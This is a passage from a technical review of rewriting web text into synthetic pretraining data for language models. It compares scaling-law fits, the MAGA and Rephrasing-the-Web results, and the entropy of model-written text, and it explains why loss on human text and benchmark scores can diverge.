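Here u is the weight of the part that natural text covers better, and p is how probable that part is under the rewrites, relative to natural text. The corresponding constants for the part that rewrites cover better are v and q. As R rises, the term in u grows because the mixture contains less natural text, while the term in v shrinks because the added rewrites cover what natural text covers less well.

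The researchers fitted this to models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational value, and on its FinePhrase rewrites. The test set was Paloma. Their constants (E₀ = 0.701, u = 0.0241, p = 0.0246, v = 0.0113, q = 0.0001) give these floors in bits per byte:

| Synthetic share | Cost of lost natural text | Cost of missing rewrites | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.104 | 0.806 |
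| 10% | 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.730 |
| 32% | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.723 |
| 100% | 0.089 | 0 | 0.790 |

The first 10% of rewritten text brings more than 90% of the possible gain, and going from 10% to 32% adds only 0.007. Removing the last of the natural text raises the loss substantially, much as it did for the models Zhu and colleagues trained on Cosmopedia.

In this law, R affects the floor and the repetition penalty but not the terms for model size and training length. This reflects the researchers' central assumption that rewrites change what a model converges to but not how fast it converges. The data fit this assumption well. The researchers took the best runs at nine computing budgets, the largest over 3,000 times the smallest, and subtracted the loss of the natural-text model at each budget. The 82 results lay on one curve with a typical error of 0.0044 bits per byte.

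### The best share depends on the test text

Roberts and colleagues then trained four models with 10^22 floating-point operations each, about 33 times the largest compute budget they had used to make the forecast. All four had 21.9 billion parameters and were trained on 76 billion tokens, and they differed only in the share of training data that was synthetic.

| Measurement | 0% | 32% | 50% | 100% |
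|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paloma, average of 16 sources (bits per byte) | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 1.052 |
| C4, a general web crawl within Paloma | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.833 | 0.874 |
| Gold-answer loss, question answering | 0.731 | 0.700 | 0.698 | 0.719 |
| Gold-answer loss, mathematics | 1.33 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Gold-answer loss, code | 1.04 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy, question answering | 61.9% | 62.2% | 62.0% | 59.4% |

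The law predicted that a 32% share would be best for Paloma, and of the four models, the one trained with that share did have the lowest loss, within 1.1% of the predicted value. On C4, however, rewriting brought no improvement, and for mathematics and code the best model was the one trained with no natural text.

The improvement on Paloma varied widely by source. About a third of the drop in average loss from 1.061 to 0.983 comes from one source, a collection of code in 100 programming languages, where the loss fell from 1.106 to 0.694. RedPajama and five social-media sources, including 4chan and Gab, account for most of the rest. The average improvement was less than 0.007 bits per byte on the eight sources made up mainly of web pages, Wikipedia articles, news and scientific papers. Paloma weights its sources equally, so the programming source affects the average as much as C4 does.

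FineWeb-Edu's filter explains at least some of this pattern. The filter selects educational prose, so a model trained on that collection has seen very little code. The rewrites contain a little code, up to 0.8% of lines, and many tables and lists. Rewriting tended to help most on the sources that the natural-text model predicted worst, although with 16 sources the correlation was only suggestive. When the researchers switched to DCLM, which already gave a lower Paloma loss than FineWeb-Edu, the estimated best share dropped to 8% and the gain to 0.006.

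The best share of rewrites therefore varies even between two tests of human text. It is zero on C4 and a third of the mixture on Paloma's average.

### Does paraphrasing fade with scale?

Qin and colleagues expect paraphrasing to become ineffective for models with about 7 billion parameters or more. Roberts and colleagues offer their 22-billion-parameter model as a counterexample. They also estimate that the best share of synthetic data grows with the computing budget, from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 operations to 32% at 10^22.

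That model's result seems to conflict sharply with Qin and colleagues' equation. The model was trained on about 52 billion natural tokens and 24 billion rewritten ones. Under the equation, the rewritten tokens are worth only about 8 billion fresh ones, so the model should have done worse than one trained on 76 billion natural tokens. But it did better, by 0.078 bits per byte.

Most of the conflict comes from differences in the test text. Qin and colleagues tested on documents from the same collection as their training text. In their equation, E is constant and η can't exceed 1, so a paraphrase is at best as good as another real document. The Roberts law gives the same result when the test text matches the natural text, because the loss floor is then lowest with no synthetic text. Paloma contains a lot of text unlike FineWeb-Edu, and the rewrites helped on that text. On C4's ordinary web pages,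 the large model gained nothing from them. The large model's success on Paloma shows that rewrites can fill gaps in a narrow corpus, but it doesn't test the projection for text of the same kind as the corpus.

The best share of synthetic text also grows with scale because rewriting adds proportionally less compute for larger models. Roberts and colleagues count the compute used to write the synthetic text, which Qin and colleagues leave out. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and rewriting a token with the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 takes about 6.8 billion operations. For a model with 550 million parameters, the best size at 10^19 operations, rewriting a token takes twice as much compute as training on it. For the model with 21.9 billion parameters, rewriting adds about 5%. The law's loss floor is lowest at a share of about 33% at every scale, so although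 larger developers should use more rewrites, the law doesn't make each rewrite any more useful to a large model.

In Qin and colleagues' equation, the benefit of paraphrasing fades with scale mostly because the supply of fresh data grows. They compare models at a fixed ratio of fresh tokens to parameters, so a bigger model always comes with a bigger corpus. Their ceiling on the benefit of paraphrasing is proportional to D^−1.52 × N^0.22, where D is the number of fresh tokens and N is the number of parameters. With the corpus held fixed, a larger model therefore gets slightly more out of paraphrases. A 7-billion-parameter model with 140 billion fresh tokens has a ceiling of about 0.03, so paraphrases could be worth at most 3% of the corpus. With 14 billion fresh tokens, the ceiling is about 1, equivalent to doubling the corpus. These figures extrapolate well beyond the largest model in the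 study, but the predicted advantage for larger models fits Kim and colleagues' finding that a larger model gained more from rephrasings of the same 200 million tokens.

It also fits a second experiment by Roberts and colleagues, in which natural text was scarce. They limited themselves to 5 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and increased the computing budget from the equivalent of 3 passes over it to 24. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the best share of rewritten text rose from 13% to 71%. At the largest budget, the model trained on natural text alone overfitted badly. Its Paloma loss fell to 1.241 during training but ended at 1.512, while a mixture that was 47% rewritten text reached 1.178.

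The rewriter in that experiment was no larger than the model trained on its rewrites. It had learned from the same 5 billion tokens, plus 4,000 sample rewrites by a stronger model that taught it to follow the instructions, so it could add very little outside knowledge. This makes it hard to attribute the gains to a small model copying one trained on more text, which remains a possible explanation in the experiments that used Llama or SmolLM2.

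### Loss on the answer and getting the answer right

The impressive figures for mathematics and code are losses on reference solutions. Nobody in that experiment checked whether the models could solve the problems, or ran the code they wrote. One of the FinePhrase styles is mathematical, so some of the fall from 1.33 to 0.80 may come from the models learning what a worked solution looks like.

The two measurements can diverge widely on individual tests. On MMLU, the half-synthetic model had a lower gold-answer loss than the natural-text model (0.809 against 0.850), but its accuracy was half a percentage point lower, at 44.4%. On HellaSwag, the losses were equal, but accuracy fell from 73.8% to 72.5%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 56.6%. In mathematics, the loss more than halved on a set of competition problems but rose from 2.79 to 3.14 on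 TheoremQA, whose questions require university-level theorems.

The overall accuracy figures are a more serious problem for the view. The model trained entirely on rewrites had a slightly better Paloma loss than the natural-text model and a better gold-answer loss on questions, but its accuracy was 2.5 points lower. A smaller all-synthetic model with the same training budget scored nearly the same, 59.7%, so an unlucky run probably doesn't explain the result. The 32% mixture had the best human-text loss and the best accuracy of the four, but it was only 0.3 points more accurate than the natural-text model. That small difference is not surprising if most of the mixture's gain in loss was on code and social media.

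Gold-answer loss is still useful on tests where small models only guess. Roberts and colleagues also checked their choice of this measure by fitting the law directly to question-answering accuracy. At 10^22 operations, the best share was 64% when fitted to accuracy and 75% when fitted to gold-answer loss on the same questions. Both shares are large, about twice the one obtained with Paloma.

Other results suggest that human-text loss is reliable only for large differences. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares a baseline with seven models whose training text was altered in various ways during training. All seven had lower validation loss than the baseline and beat its average accuracy of 41.0%, but ranking them by loss did not give the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Some of that mismatch must be noise, because the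 models were small and the five benchmarks were short.

The pattern may not hold everywhere. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published data on how task performance varies with pretraining loss. They found that the data closely fit a linear trend, after suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) gives examples of models with the same validation loss but different scores on MMLU and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. It attributes the difference to the loss weighting all tokens equally.

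The objection that the models tested were too small is weaker than it was. Qin and colleagues tested models of up to 600 million parameters and Kim and colleagues up to 1.5 billion, but the Roberts experiments found the same relation between synthetic share and Paloma loss in models of up to nearly 22 billion. Those large models were trained on only 3.5 tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20, so it remains uncertain what would happen in a commercial run of many trillions of tokens.

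### When the training corpus changes

The most substantial challenge comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, or saved copies of models at different points in training, to study how loss on general text relates to gold-answer loss on benchmarks. For any one training corpus, the relation followed a smooth curve:

task loss ≈ K × (text loss − E_text)^k + E_task

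E_text and E_task are the lowest losses a model trained on that corpus could reach on each kind of text. The researchers then changed one factor at a time. Model size, context length and the settings of the training algorithm had almost no effect on the curve. Changing the tokenizer had little effect, as did replacing Llama's design with Mamba, which processes text in a very different way. Changing the training corpus had a large effect.

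Their comparison of three Llama models, each with 417 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens, shows the size of the shift. Losses are in nats, and the last column is calculated from the separate benchmark figures.

| Training corpus | Human-text loss, average of 5 sets | Gold-answer loss, average of 5 benchmarks | Same, without MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 4.49 |
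| C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 4.65 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted material | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.74 |

The FineWeb-Edu and C4 models tie on average human-text loss, but their benchmark results are far apart. The Pile model has the lowest average loss, largely because the Pile is one of the five test sets. Its loss there is 2.75, compared with 3.89 and 4.05 for the other two. A developer who chose by average human-text loss would not have picked the model with the best benchmark results.

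More than four fifths of the gap between the FineWeb-Edu and C4 models comes from MMLU, where their losses were 2.24 and 5.33. Models this small can answer hardly any MMLU questions, so the difference probably comes more from predicting the form of an exam answer than from getting it right. Without MMLU, the gap shrinks from 0.74 to 0.16 nats, and the C4 model is ahead on HellaSwag and PIQA. The averages reflect a real shift but overstate how much of it is a difference in general ability.

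None of the corpora in that study contained a deliberate share of synthetic text, so it can't show directly what rewriting does. But it helps explain why Qin and colleagues found a single curve, since all their models trained on Dolma 3 or paraphrases of it, and the natural documents were always part of the mixture. Mayilvahanan and colleagues would also expect models with closely matched training text to share a curve. The model that Roberts and colleagues trained only on rewrites behaved more like one trained on a different corpus. Its Paloma loss was nearly the same as the natural-text model's, but its accuracy was clearly lower.

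## The view that loss on human text also misjudges models trained on synthetic data

Some models have a higher loss on human text than their rivals but do better on tasks, so a developer who relied on that loss would reject them. In the main example, *MAGA* (Hao, Shen and Li, 2025), researchers at the Chinese technology company ByteDance trained models mostly on rewritten web pages. The models scored higher than a baseline on benchmarks, but their validation loss (the loss on text set aside for testing) was also higher. The researchers concluded that a rise in validation loss isn't enough to diagnose model collapse. Their results do show that loss and task scores can rise together, but the benchmark gain is much narrower than the averages suggest.

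### Rewriting each page for five audiences

MAGA is short for "massive genre-audience" reformulation. A small language model reads a web page and proposes five pairs of genre and audience. A second small model then rewrites the page once for each pair. Both are versions of an in-house model with 3.3 billion parameters, trained on examples from a larger model.

One of their source pages briefly discussed when chemistry teachers should switch between activity and quiet study. The proposed versions included an academic paper for chemistry teachers, a guide for parents, and a popular-science story for 12- to 15-year-olds who find chemistry difficult. In the story, a bored pupil called Xiao Ming watches his teacher pour a powder into a clear liquid.

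Hao and colleagues require only "limited consistency" between a rewrite and its source, a much looser standard than ordinary rephrasing. A large model graded sample rewrites from 1 to 5, with instructions to deduct points only if a rewrite no longer seemed to come from the source or kept none of its content, and not for adding or omitting information. More than 92% of the rewrites scored 3 or higher.

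The researchers used this method to turn 195 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu into 770 billion tokens of rewrites. They then trained models with 134 million, 377 million and 1.7 billion parameters on three mixtures. Each mixture contained 11.65% synthetic textbooks from a later version of Cosmopedia, 5.80% mathematical web pages and 1.66% Python code. The rest, about four fifths, was FineWeb-Edu in the baseline, rewrites in "MAGA-Only", and one part FineWeb-Edu to four parts rewrites in "MAGA-Mix". The baseline was therefore about 12% synthetic and MAGA-Mix about 76%.

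The mixtures also differed in how often they repeated text. The 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens, so the baseline went through FineWeb-Edu just over four times. MAGA-Mix didn't complete even one pass over either the original pages or the rewrites.

### Two benchmarks supply nearly all of the gain

The scores below are percentages for the 1.7-billion-parameter models. SmolLM, Hugging Face's model of the same size, also trained on a trillion tokens, but its training data contained a larger proportion of Cosmopedia.

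| Benchmark | SmolLM | Baseline | MAGA-Mix | MAGA-Only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 59.95 | 59.63 | 60.36 | 59.02 |
| WinoGrande | 54.70 | 57.38 | 57.46 | 57.06 |
| HellaSwag | 62.83 | 65.19 | 65.52 | 62.67 |
| MMLU | 39.35 | 39.40 | 40.79 | 40.34 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 10.92 | 12.11 | 14.10 | 13.51 |
| CommonsenseQA | 38.00 | 42.59 | 41.11 | 36.61 |
| OpenBookQA | 42.60 | 45.60 | 42.80 | 45.20 |
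| PIQA | 75.90 | 76.88 | 77.53 | 76.71 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 13.14 | 4.95 | 20.42 | 19.78 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4.62 | 7.81 | 13.87 | 13.57 |
| Average of all ten | 40.20 | 41.15 | 43.40 | 42.45 |
| Average without TriviaQA and GSM8K | 48.03 | 49.85 | 49.96 | 48.89 |

MAGA-Mix beats the baseline by an average of 2.24 points. (Hao and colleagues report 2.15, which doesn't match their scores.) TriviaQA, with a gain of 15.47 points, and GSM8K, with 6.06, account for 96% of the total gain. The average gain on the other eight benchmarks is 0.11 points.

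The smaller models follow the same pattern. At 377 million parameters the average gain is 0.95 points, and TriviaQA accounts for almost three quarters of it. At 134 million the average gain is 0.26 points, and TriviaQA accounts for more than three quarters. Hao and colleagues point out that the benefit grows with model size. That is true of the ten-benchmark average, but the gains on the other eight benchmarks, which are 0.05, 0.29 and 0.11 points from the smallest model to the largest, show no trend.

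MAGA-Only's lead depends even more on the same two tests. It beats the baseline by 1.3 points on average across all ten benchmarks, but trails it by about one point on average across the other eight, with a drop of six points on CommonsenseQA.

The baseline's TriviaQA score is also suspiciously low, at 4.95% against 13.14% for SmolLM, although the baseline beats SmolLM on eight of the other nine benchmarks. The smaller baselines also trail on TriviaQA, scoring 0.02% and 0.29% against 1.08% and 2.27% for the matching SmolLM models. Hao and colleagues attribute SmolLM's advantage to the larger proportion of Cosmopedia, a synthetic dataset, in its training data, and they think synthetic text makes learning more efficient. But that doesn't explain why SmolLM does worse on most of the other benchmarks.

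A simpler explanation is that the models differed in the form of their answers. They were tested on TriviaQA without example questions, so the prompt didn't show that a short answer was expected. Textbooks and rewrites probably contain more direct questions and answers than web pages do, so a model trained mostly on web pages may have learned a fact but still continue the text in a way that earns no credit. If the baseline had matched SmolLM on TriviaQA, the average gain from MAGA-Mix would have been 1.42 points.

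The GSM8K gain, from 7.81% to 13.87%, is harder to dismiss. Each prompt included five worked examples, which showed the models what an answer should look like. With 1,319 problems in the test, the gain is about five standard errors. Hao and colleagues attribute it to the genres they asked for, including lessons and worked problems, which would make it a real but specific benefit.

MAGA-Mix's validation loss got worse, while its scores barely moved on eight benchmarks and improved on two. These scores don't establish that it is a better model in general. They are still a problem for using loss on human text as a guide, because on the single curve that Qin and colleagues found, a model with a higher loss should also have lower scores.

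A second set of experiments, on models of up to 13 billion parameters, gives better evidence of a broad gain. Hao and colleagues supposed that a developer has 50 billion tokens of good text and 450 billion of ordinary web text, and wants to train on 700 billion. The baseline repeated everything 1.4 times. The alternatives were to repeat only the good text, five times in all, or to add 200 billion tokens of rewrites of it. These are the average gains over the baseline, in points:

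| Model size | Repeating the good text | Adding rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| 377 million | 0.89 | 1.46 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.53 | 2.67 |
| 7 billion | 1.23 | 3.59 |
| 13 billion | 1.41 | 3.73 |

In this experiment, the models saw example questions before answering, including five for TriviaQA. Training on rewrites beat training on repeated text by a margin that grew with model size on ARC, GSM8K and the reading tests DROP and RACE. The margin varied on TriviaQA, so the growing gain doesn't seem to come from quiz questions. Validation loss was again higher with the rewrites than in the baseline. The researchers published the benchmark results as curves from a private evaluation kit, so they are harder to check than the smaller models' scores.

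### Which kinds of text became harder to predict

The increase in loss varied by source. The validation text was a sample of 100 million tokens from the baseline's sources, and Hao and colleagues plotted the loss on each source separately. The models trained on rewrites had a higher loss on FineWeb-Edu, which is unsurprising because the baseline was trained on five times as much of it as MAGA-Mix was. Loss on the mathematical web pages also rose, even though all of the mixtures contained the same share of them. One possible reason is that those pages share features such as menus, links and untidy formatting with other web pages, and the rewrites have few of these features.

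The models trained on rewrites did better than the baseline on Cosmopedia, as expected, since Cosmopedia is explanatory prose written by a language model. On Python code, the rewrites raised the loss at 134 million and 377 million parameters but lowered it at 1.7 billion. Code was 1.66% of every mixture, so a change in the amount of code can't explain the reversal. Synthetic text may harm larger models less, but the evidence here is one reversal on one kind of text.

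The researchers then looked at where in a document the extra loss occurred. They compared a model trained on real data with one trained on MAGA-Mix, and for each token i they calculated

d(i) = loss of the MAGA-Mix model − loss of the real-data model

They averaged d over a sliding window covering 5% of the document and looked for the first position where the absolute value of that average exceeded |μ| + kσ. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of d over the whole document, and k sets how unusual the window must be. For example, in a document of 1,000 tokens with μ = 0.1, σ = 0.4 and k = 1, they would mark the first 50-token window where the average difference between the two models exceeded 0.5 nats in either direction.

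On FineWeb-Edu pages, the marked positions were mostly late in the document, and even more often when the overall difference was large. The rewrites showed no such pattern. The method finds the first unusual stretch but doesn't measure how much of the total extra loss lies there, so a page with one spike at the end could also have slightly higher loss throughout.

### Memorization and use of context

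Hao and colleagues suggest that the MAGA-Mix model learned differently because a model has limited capacity, and memorizing particular word sequences competes with learning to reason from context. Real web pages contain odd sequences left over from human editing, which a model can predict only by memorizing them. Synthetic text contains fewer, so a model trained on it would have more capacity left for general patterns. It would then predict real pages less well but do better on tasks.

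Their own examples suggest a more mundane explanation. Two of the pages with high late losses came from the same website and ended with identical boilerplate about choosing a region and language. A model that has gone through FineWeb-Edu several times will have memorized such a footer, and there is no reason to want it to. The researchers acknowledge that careful cleaning should have removed this text, and that they examined only a few selected cases.

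If boilerplate accounts for most of the extra loss, the baseline's loss is lower partly because it memorized website footers. That would be a good argument against this validation set, but it isn't evidence that the other model uses context better. A model that used context better should do relatively well on tokens late in a document, since those have the most context before them.

TriviaQA is another difficulty for the hypothesis. MAGA-Mix gained most there, and answering quiz questions without a passage to consult depends mostly on memory. The hypothesis can still hold if the model loses exact wording but keeps the facts. Reading the same fact in several versions might even make it easier to recall. In support, *Recycling the Web* (2025) reports that adding rewritten text raised scores on a set of knowledge tests that includes TriviaQA from 44.0% to 45.7% at 3 billion parameters, and from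 51.3% to 54.3% at 7 billion. Those tests included example questions, so answer format is a less likely explanation for the gains. However, the gains are far smaller than 15 points.

The memorization half of the hypothesis would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could compare the two models on pages that the baseline had trained on and on similar pages that it had never seen. If the baseline's advantage comes from memorized wording, it should shrink on the new pages. Scoring the validation pages again without menus and footers would show how much of the gap comes from boilerplate. Researchers could also test use of context by asking both models the same questions with and without a passage that contains the answer. If the hypothesis is right, the model trained on rewrites should gain more from the passage. Hao and colleagues ran none of these tests, and they call for further research on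 the question.

### Strict and relaxed rewriting

A higher loss sometimes does indicate a real problem. Hao and colleagues trained two more versions of the rewriting model, one with a strict prompt that required fidelity to the source and one with a relaxed prompt that required only the same general topic. The large model graded 15,355 rewrites from each version. It gave 4 or 5 to 71% of the standard rewrites and 78% of the strict ones, but gave 1 or 2 to 60% of the relaxed ones.

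The researchers then trained models on 20 billion tokens of real text combined with each kind of rewrite. Their baseline repeated the real text ten times. The standard and strict rewrites both improved benchmark scores, but the relaxed rewrites made scores collapse. When the researchers left out the real text, the relaxed rewrites ruined performance on knowledge tests, although reasoning and mathematics improved a little. The relaxed rewriter had produced only 40 billion tokens, half as many as the others, so the models trained on its output also saw more repetition. Still, the most likely cause is the loss of facts, since a story on the same general topic as a page need not contain any of the page's facts.

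Hao and colleagues report that validation loss in these experiments, too, was well above that of the models trained on real data. High loss thus accompanied better scores for the standard rewrites and much worse scores for the relaxed ones. A developer who ignored the loss because of the first result would have missed the second. With the strict rewrites, validation loss worsened late in training, much as it does when a model is trained on the same data too many times, yet benchmark scores improved.

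Hao, Zhu and colleagues have since softened their wording. Their 2025 abstract mentions "limitations" in using validation loss to detect collapse. The version for the machine-learning conference ICLR, *Reformulation for Pretraining Data Augmentation* (2026), mentions "nuances" in standard loss metrics.

### Worse on C4, better on the Pile

A milder version of the mismatch appeared a year before MAGA. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) asked a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to rephrase passages of C4 in several styles, including Wikipedia-like prose and a question-and-answer format. They mixed the rephrasings with the original text in equal parts and trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Compared with training on C4 alone, this worsened perplexity on held-out C4 text by less than one point but improved it on 21 domains of the Pile. The size of the improvement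 is unclear, because Maini and colleagues report an average of more than 10% in their abstract and about 50% in their results.

They consider the comparison on C4 unfair. The C4-only model was trained to minimize expected loss on C4, and the other model to minimize it on the mixture, so the C4-only model has an advantage on C4 regardless of its other abilities. The same objection applies to MAGA's validation loss, since Hao and colleagues took their validation text from the baseline's own sources. They did not test on an outside collection such as the Pile, where the rewrites might have helped.

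On eight general benchmarks, the model trained on the mixture averaged 49.4%, against 47.3% for one trained on all of C4. As with MAGA, most of the gain came from two tests. TruthfulQA and BoolQ accounted for almost nine tenths of it. The BoolQ score of 62.2% is about what a model would get by always answering "yes". On five specialized tests, mostly in science and medicine, the gain was 2.0 points and was spread more evenly across the tests.

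Maini and colleagues found a clearer mismatch between perplexity and benchmark scores when they removed the human text. A model trained only on question-and-answer rephrasings averaged 48.2% on general benchmarks and 43.8% on specialized ones, compared with 48.4% and 45.0% when the training data also included C4. But without C4, perplexity was significantly worse on many parts of the Pile. The researchers think this is because rephrased text is very clean, with few of the special characters, tags and unusual styles found in real web data. Benchmark questions don't require these.

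Later work suggests that the increase in loss on C4 depends on how much human text is available. Rephrasing lowered the loss for Kim and colleagues even on the same kind of text as their human pages, but they had so few of those pages that the alternative was to repeat them many times, which eventually does harm. The baseline in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* reached its lowest validation loss after 16 passes and got steadily worse over the remaining 84. The C4 model made fewer than two passes over its data and the largest MAGA baseline made about four, few enough for repeated text to remain useful. In those experiments, the rewrites replaced human text that the model could still learn from.

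Other evidence also suggests that models trained on rephrased text don't simply absorb the rewriter's knowledge. Maini and colleagues found that rephrasings from two small models led to lower perplexity than those from a larger, 13-billion-parameter model, and *BeyondWeb* (2025) also reports that a rewriter's quality doesn't predict the quality of its synthetic data. The large model that Roberts and colleagues trained on text that was 32% rewrites predicted 10 of Paloma's 16 sources better than the rewriter did, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute.

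Niklaus and colleagues varied the synthetic share of the training data from 10% to 90% in runs of 21 billion tokens, and average benchmark scores were highest between 60% and 80%. This is another sign that the best synthetic share is larger when models are judged by benchmarks than when they are judged by loss on human text. The difference may be partly due to rewrites that resemble benchmark questions.

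### The same mismatch without synthetic text

Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) found in *Perplexed by Perplexity* that human-text loss can get worse while task scores improve, even when the training mixture includes no deliberately added synthetic data. To test whether a small model could choose good training data for a large one, they trained a model with 125 million parameters on part of a collection, used it to calculate the perplexity of each remaining document, and kept half of those documents. Keeping the half with the highest perplexity worked best for the Pile, while for Dolma it was best to keep the middle half, leaving out the most and least predictable documents. They then trained models with 1 billion parameters on the full and pruned collections.

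They tested the models on 33 question-answering tasks and adjusted each accuracy to (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), so that guessing scores zero. The loss column below is calculated from their perplexities.

| Collection | Perplexity, full | Perplexity, pruned | Extra loss (nats) | Task average, full | Task average, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 7.83 | 8.51 | 0.08 | 13.73 | 15.62 |
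| Dolma | 13.53 | 14.33 | 0.06 | 13.84 | 15.35 |

The increases in loss are about as large as the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla, but here the models with higher loss did better on tasks. The gains are also broader than MAGA's. On the Pile, scores rose in world knowledge, common-sense reasoning and language understanding, but fell slightly in reading comprehension and symbolic problem solving. On Dolma, four of the five categories improved. For models with 3 billion parameters, the average gain was 2.04 points on the Pile and 0.59 on Dolma, although Ankner and colleagues compare perplexity only for the smaller models.

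Their explanation is that pruning makes the model a biased estimator of the original collection. The test set still contains the kinds of documents they removed, which the model rarely saw in training. If those documents contribute little to task performance, the model's perplexity on them can worsen while training on the rest improves its performance. The same reasoning applies to rewriting, which also moves the training text away from the test text, so a mismatch between perplexity and task performance is not evidence of anything peculiar to model-written text.

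Validation loss and benchmark scores can also move in different directions without any change of text. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes ordinary language models that kept improving on benchmarks after repeated training had started to raise their validation loss. The paper's explanation is that validation loss depends on the absolute probability of the text, while a multiple-choice score depends only on which option the model finds most probable. Suppose the right answer has a loss of 3.2 nats and a wrong one 3.0, so the model chooses wrongly. If further training raises those losses to 3.6 and 4.0, the model predicts both answers less well but now chooses correctly. This could help explain how MAGA-Mix kept its multiple-choice scores despite a higher validation loss, but it is less helpful for TriviaQA and GSM8K, where the model has to write the answer itself.

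## Whether the loss falls because the text is easier

Researchers who otherwise disagree in this debate accept that training loss tends to fall as synthetic text replaces human text. Text written by a model is usually easier to predict, so a model trained on it gets a lower loss whether or not it has become more capable. A short calculation shows how far the loss should fall, and why the same fall can occur whether the model gets much worse at predicting human text or no worse at all.

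### The loss of a perfect model

Suppose that at some point in a text the next word is w with probability p(w), and a model gives it probability q(w). The model's penalty is log(1/q(w)). Its expected penalty is the average over all the words that could come next, and since 1/q = (1/p) × (p/q), the average splits into two sums:

Σ p(w) log(1/q(w)) = Σ p(w) log(1/p(w)) + Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w))

expected loss = entropy of the text + divergence of the model from the text

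The entropy depends only on the text. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model's probabilities match the true ones exactly and positive otherwise. (The identity assumes text that the model has not memorized. A model that has read a page many times can score below the page's entropy.)

Suppose the next word in a text is one of four, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits, which is the expected loss of a perfect model. A model that gives each word a probability of 1/4 has an expected loss of 2 bits, of which only 0.25 bits comes from the model's error. If another text has only two possible words at each point, both equally likely, a perfect model of that text has a loss of 1 bit. This is 0.75 bits lower than a perfect model's loss on the first text because the second text is easier to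 predict.

According to Hugging Face's guide *The Smol Training Playbook*, training on Wikipedia produces a lower loss than training on web pages because the next token is easier to predict. The lower loss doesn't mean that the model is more capable.

When models are imperfect, the one that has learned its corpus less well can even have the lower loss. Suppose web text has an entropy of 2.00 nats and a model trained on it has a divergence of 0.25, for a loss of 2.25. Synthetic text has an entropy of 1.60, and a model trained on it has a divergence of 0.35, for a loss of 1.95. The second model has the lower loss even though its higher divergence means it is a worse fit to its own corpus.

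A model's mistakes are all in the divergence. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) illustrates this with a puzzle by the computer scientist Terry Winograd. City councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and the reader has to say who feared it. People are certain it was the councilmen, so the answer has zero entropy. A model that gives each group a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit on the answer, and all of that loss is divergence.

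A training curve doesn't show the divergence separately from the entropy. Arora and Goyal point out that separating them requires knowing how people would continue the text, and the corpus alone doesn't contain that information. Entropy makes up a larger share of the loss as the model improves. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) describes a successful model's loss as converging from above to the entropy of its data.

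### Why model-written text has lower entropy

When a language model writes, a separate procedure called a sampler picks each token using the model's probabilities. Developers usually make the sampler favor likely tokens, because unlikely ones often lead to nonsense. One method is truncation, which discards all but the most probable tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. If a sampler keeps only the top two of the four words above, their probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3, and the entropy falls from 1.75 bits to 0.92.

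Another method is to lower the temperature, T. Sampling at temperature T means raising each probability to the power 1/T, then rescaling the results so they sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the four words have probabilities of about 0.73, 0.18, 0.05 and 0.05, with an entropy of 1.19 bits.

Developers often combine a low temperature with truncation. NVIDIA's documentation page *Synthetic Data Generation* includes an example that prompts Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct for a limerick about computing, with a temperature of 0.2 and a "top_p" of 0.7. This "top_p" keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 70%. In the four-word example, that temperature alone raises the first word's probability to 0.97. Truncation then removes the other three words, leaving an entropy of zero. Hugging Face also used Mixtral to generate Cosmopedia, though it may not have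 used settings this strict.

Training after pretraining narrows the text further. Chat models learn from examples of good answers and from ratings, which reward a consistent manner. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compares replies written by people and by several models, and reports a higher diversity score for the human ones, 89.15 against 79.60. As the amount of text grows, new words also appear much faster in the human replies than in any model's. Small, medium and large models scored about the same for diversity, which the paper suggests may be due to instruction training.

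Prompt templates have a similar effect. If a developer asks for a million course units and most of them open with the same greeting, a model trained on them soon predicts the greeting with almost no loss. The generated text contains many facts that are hard to guess, but predictable phrases surround them.

Without these practices, model-written text can be harder to predict than human text. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained several simple models on FineWeb-Edu and sampled text from them at a temperature of 1, without truncation. The simplest was a bigram model, which looks only at the previous token. They then trained two-layer networks of various sizes on each kind of text and extrapolated the loss to estimate each kind's entropy.

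| Source of the text | Estimated entropy (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Bigram model | 5.40 |
| One-layer transformer | 4.04 |
| Two-layer transformer | 3.81 |
| People (FineWeb-Edu) | 3.18 |

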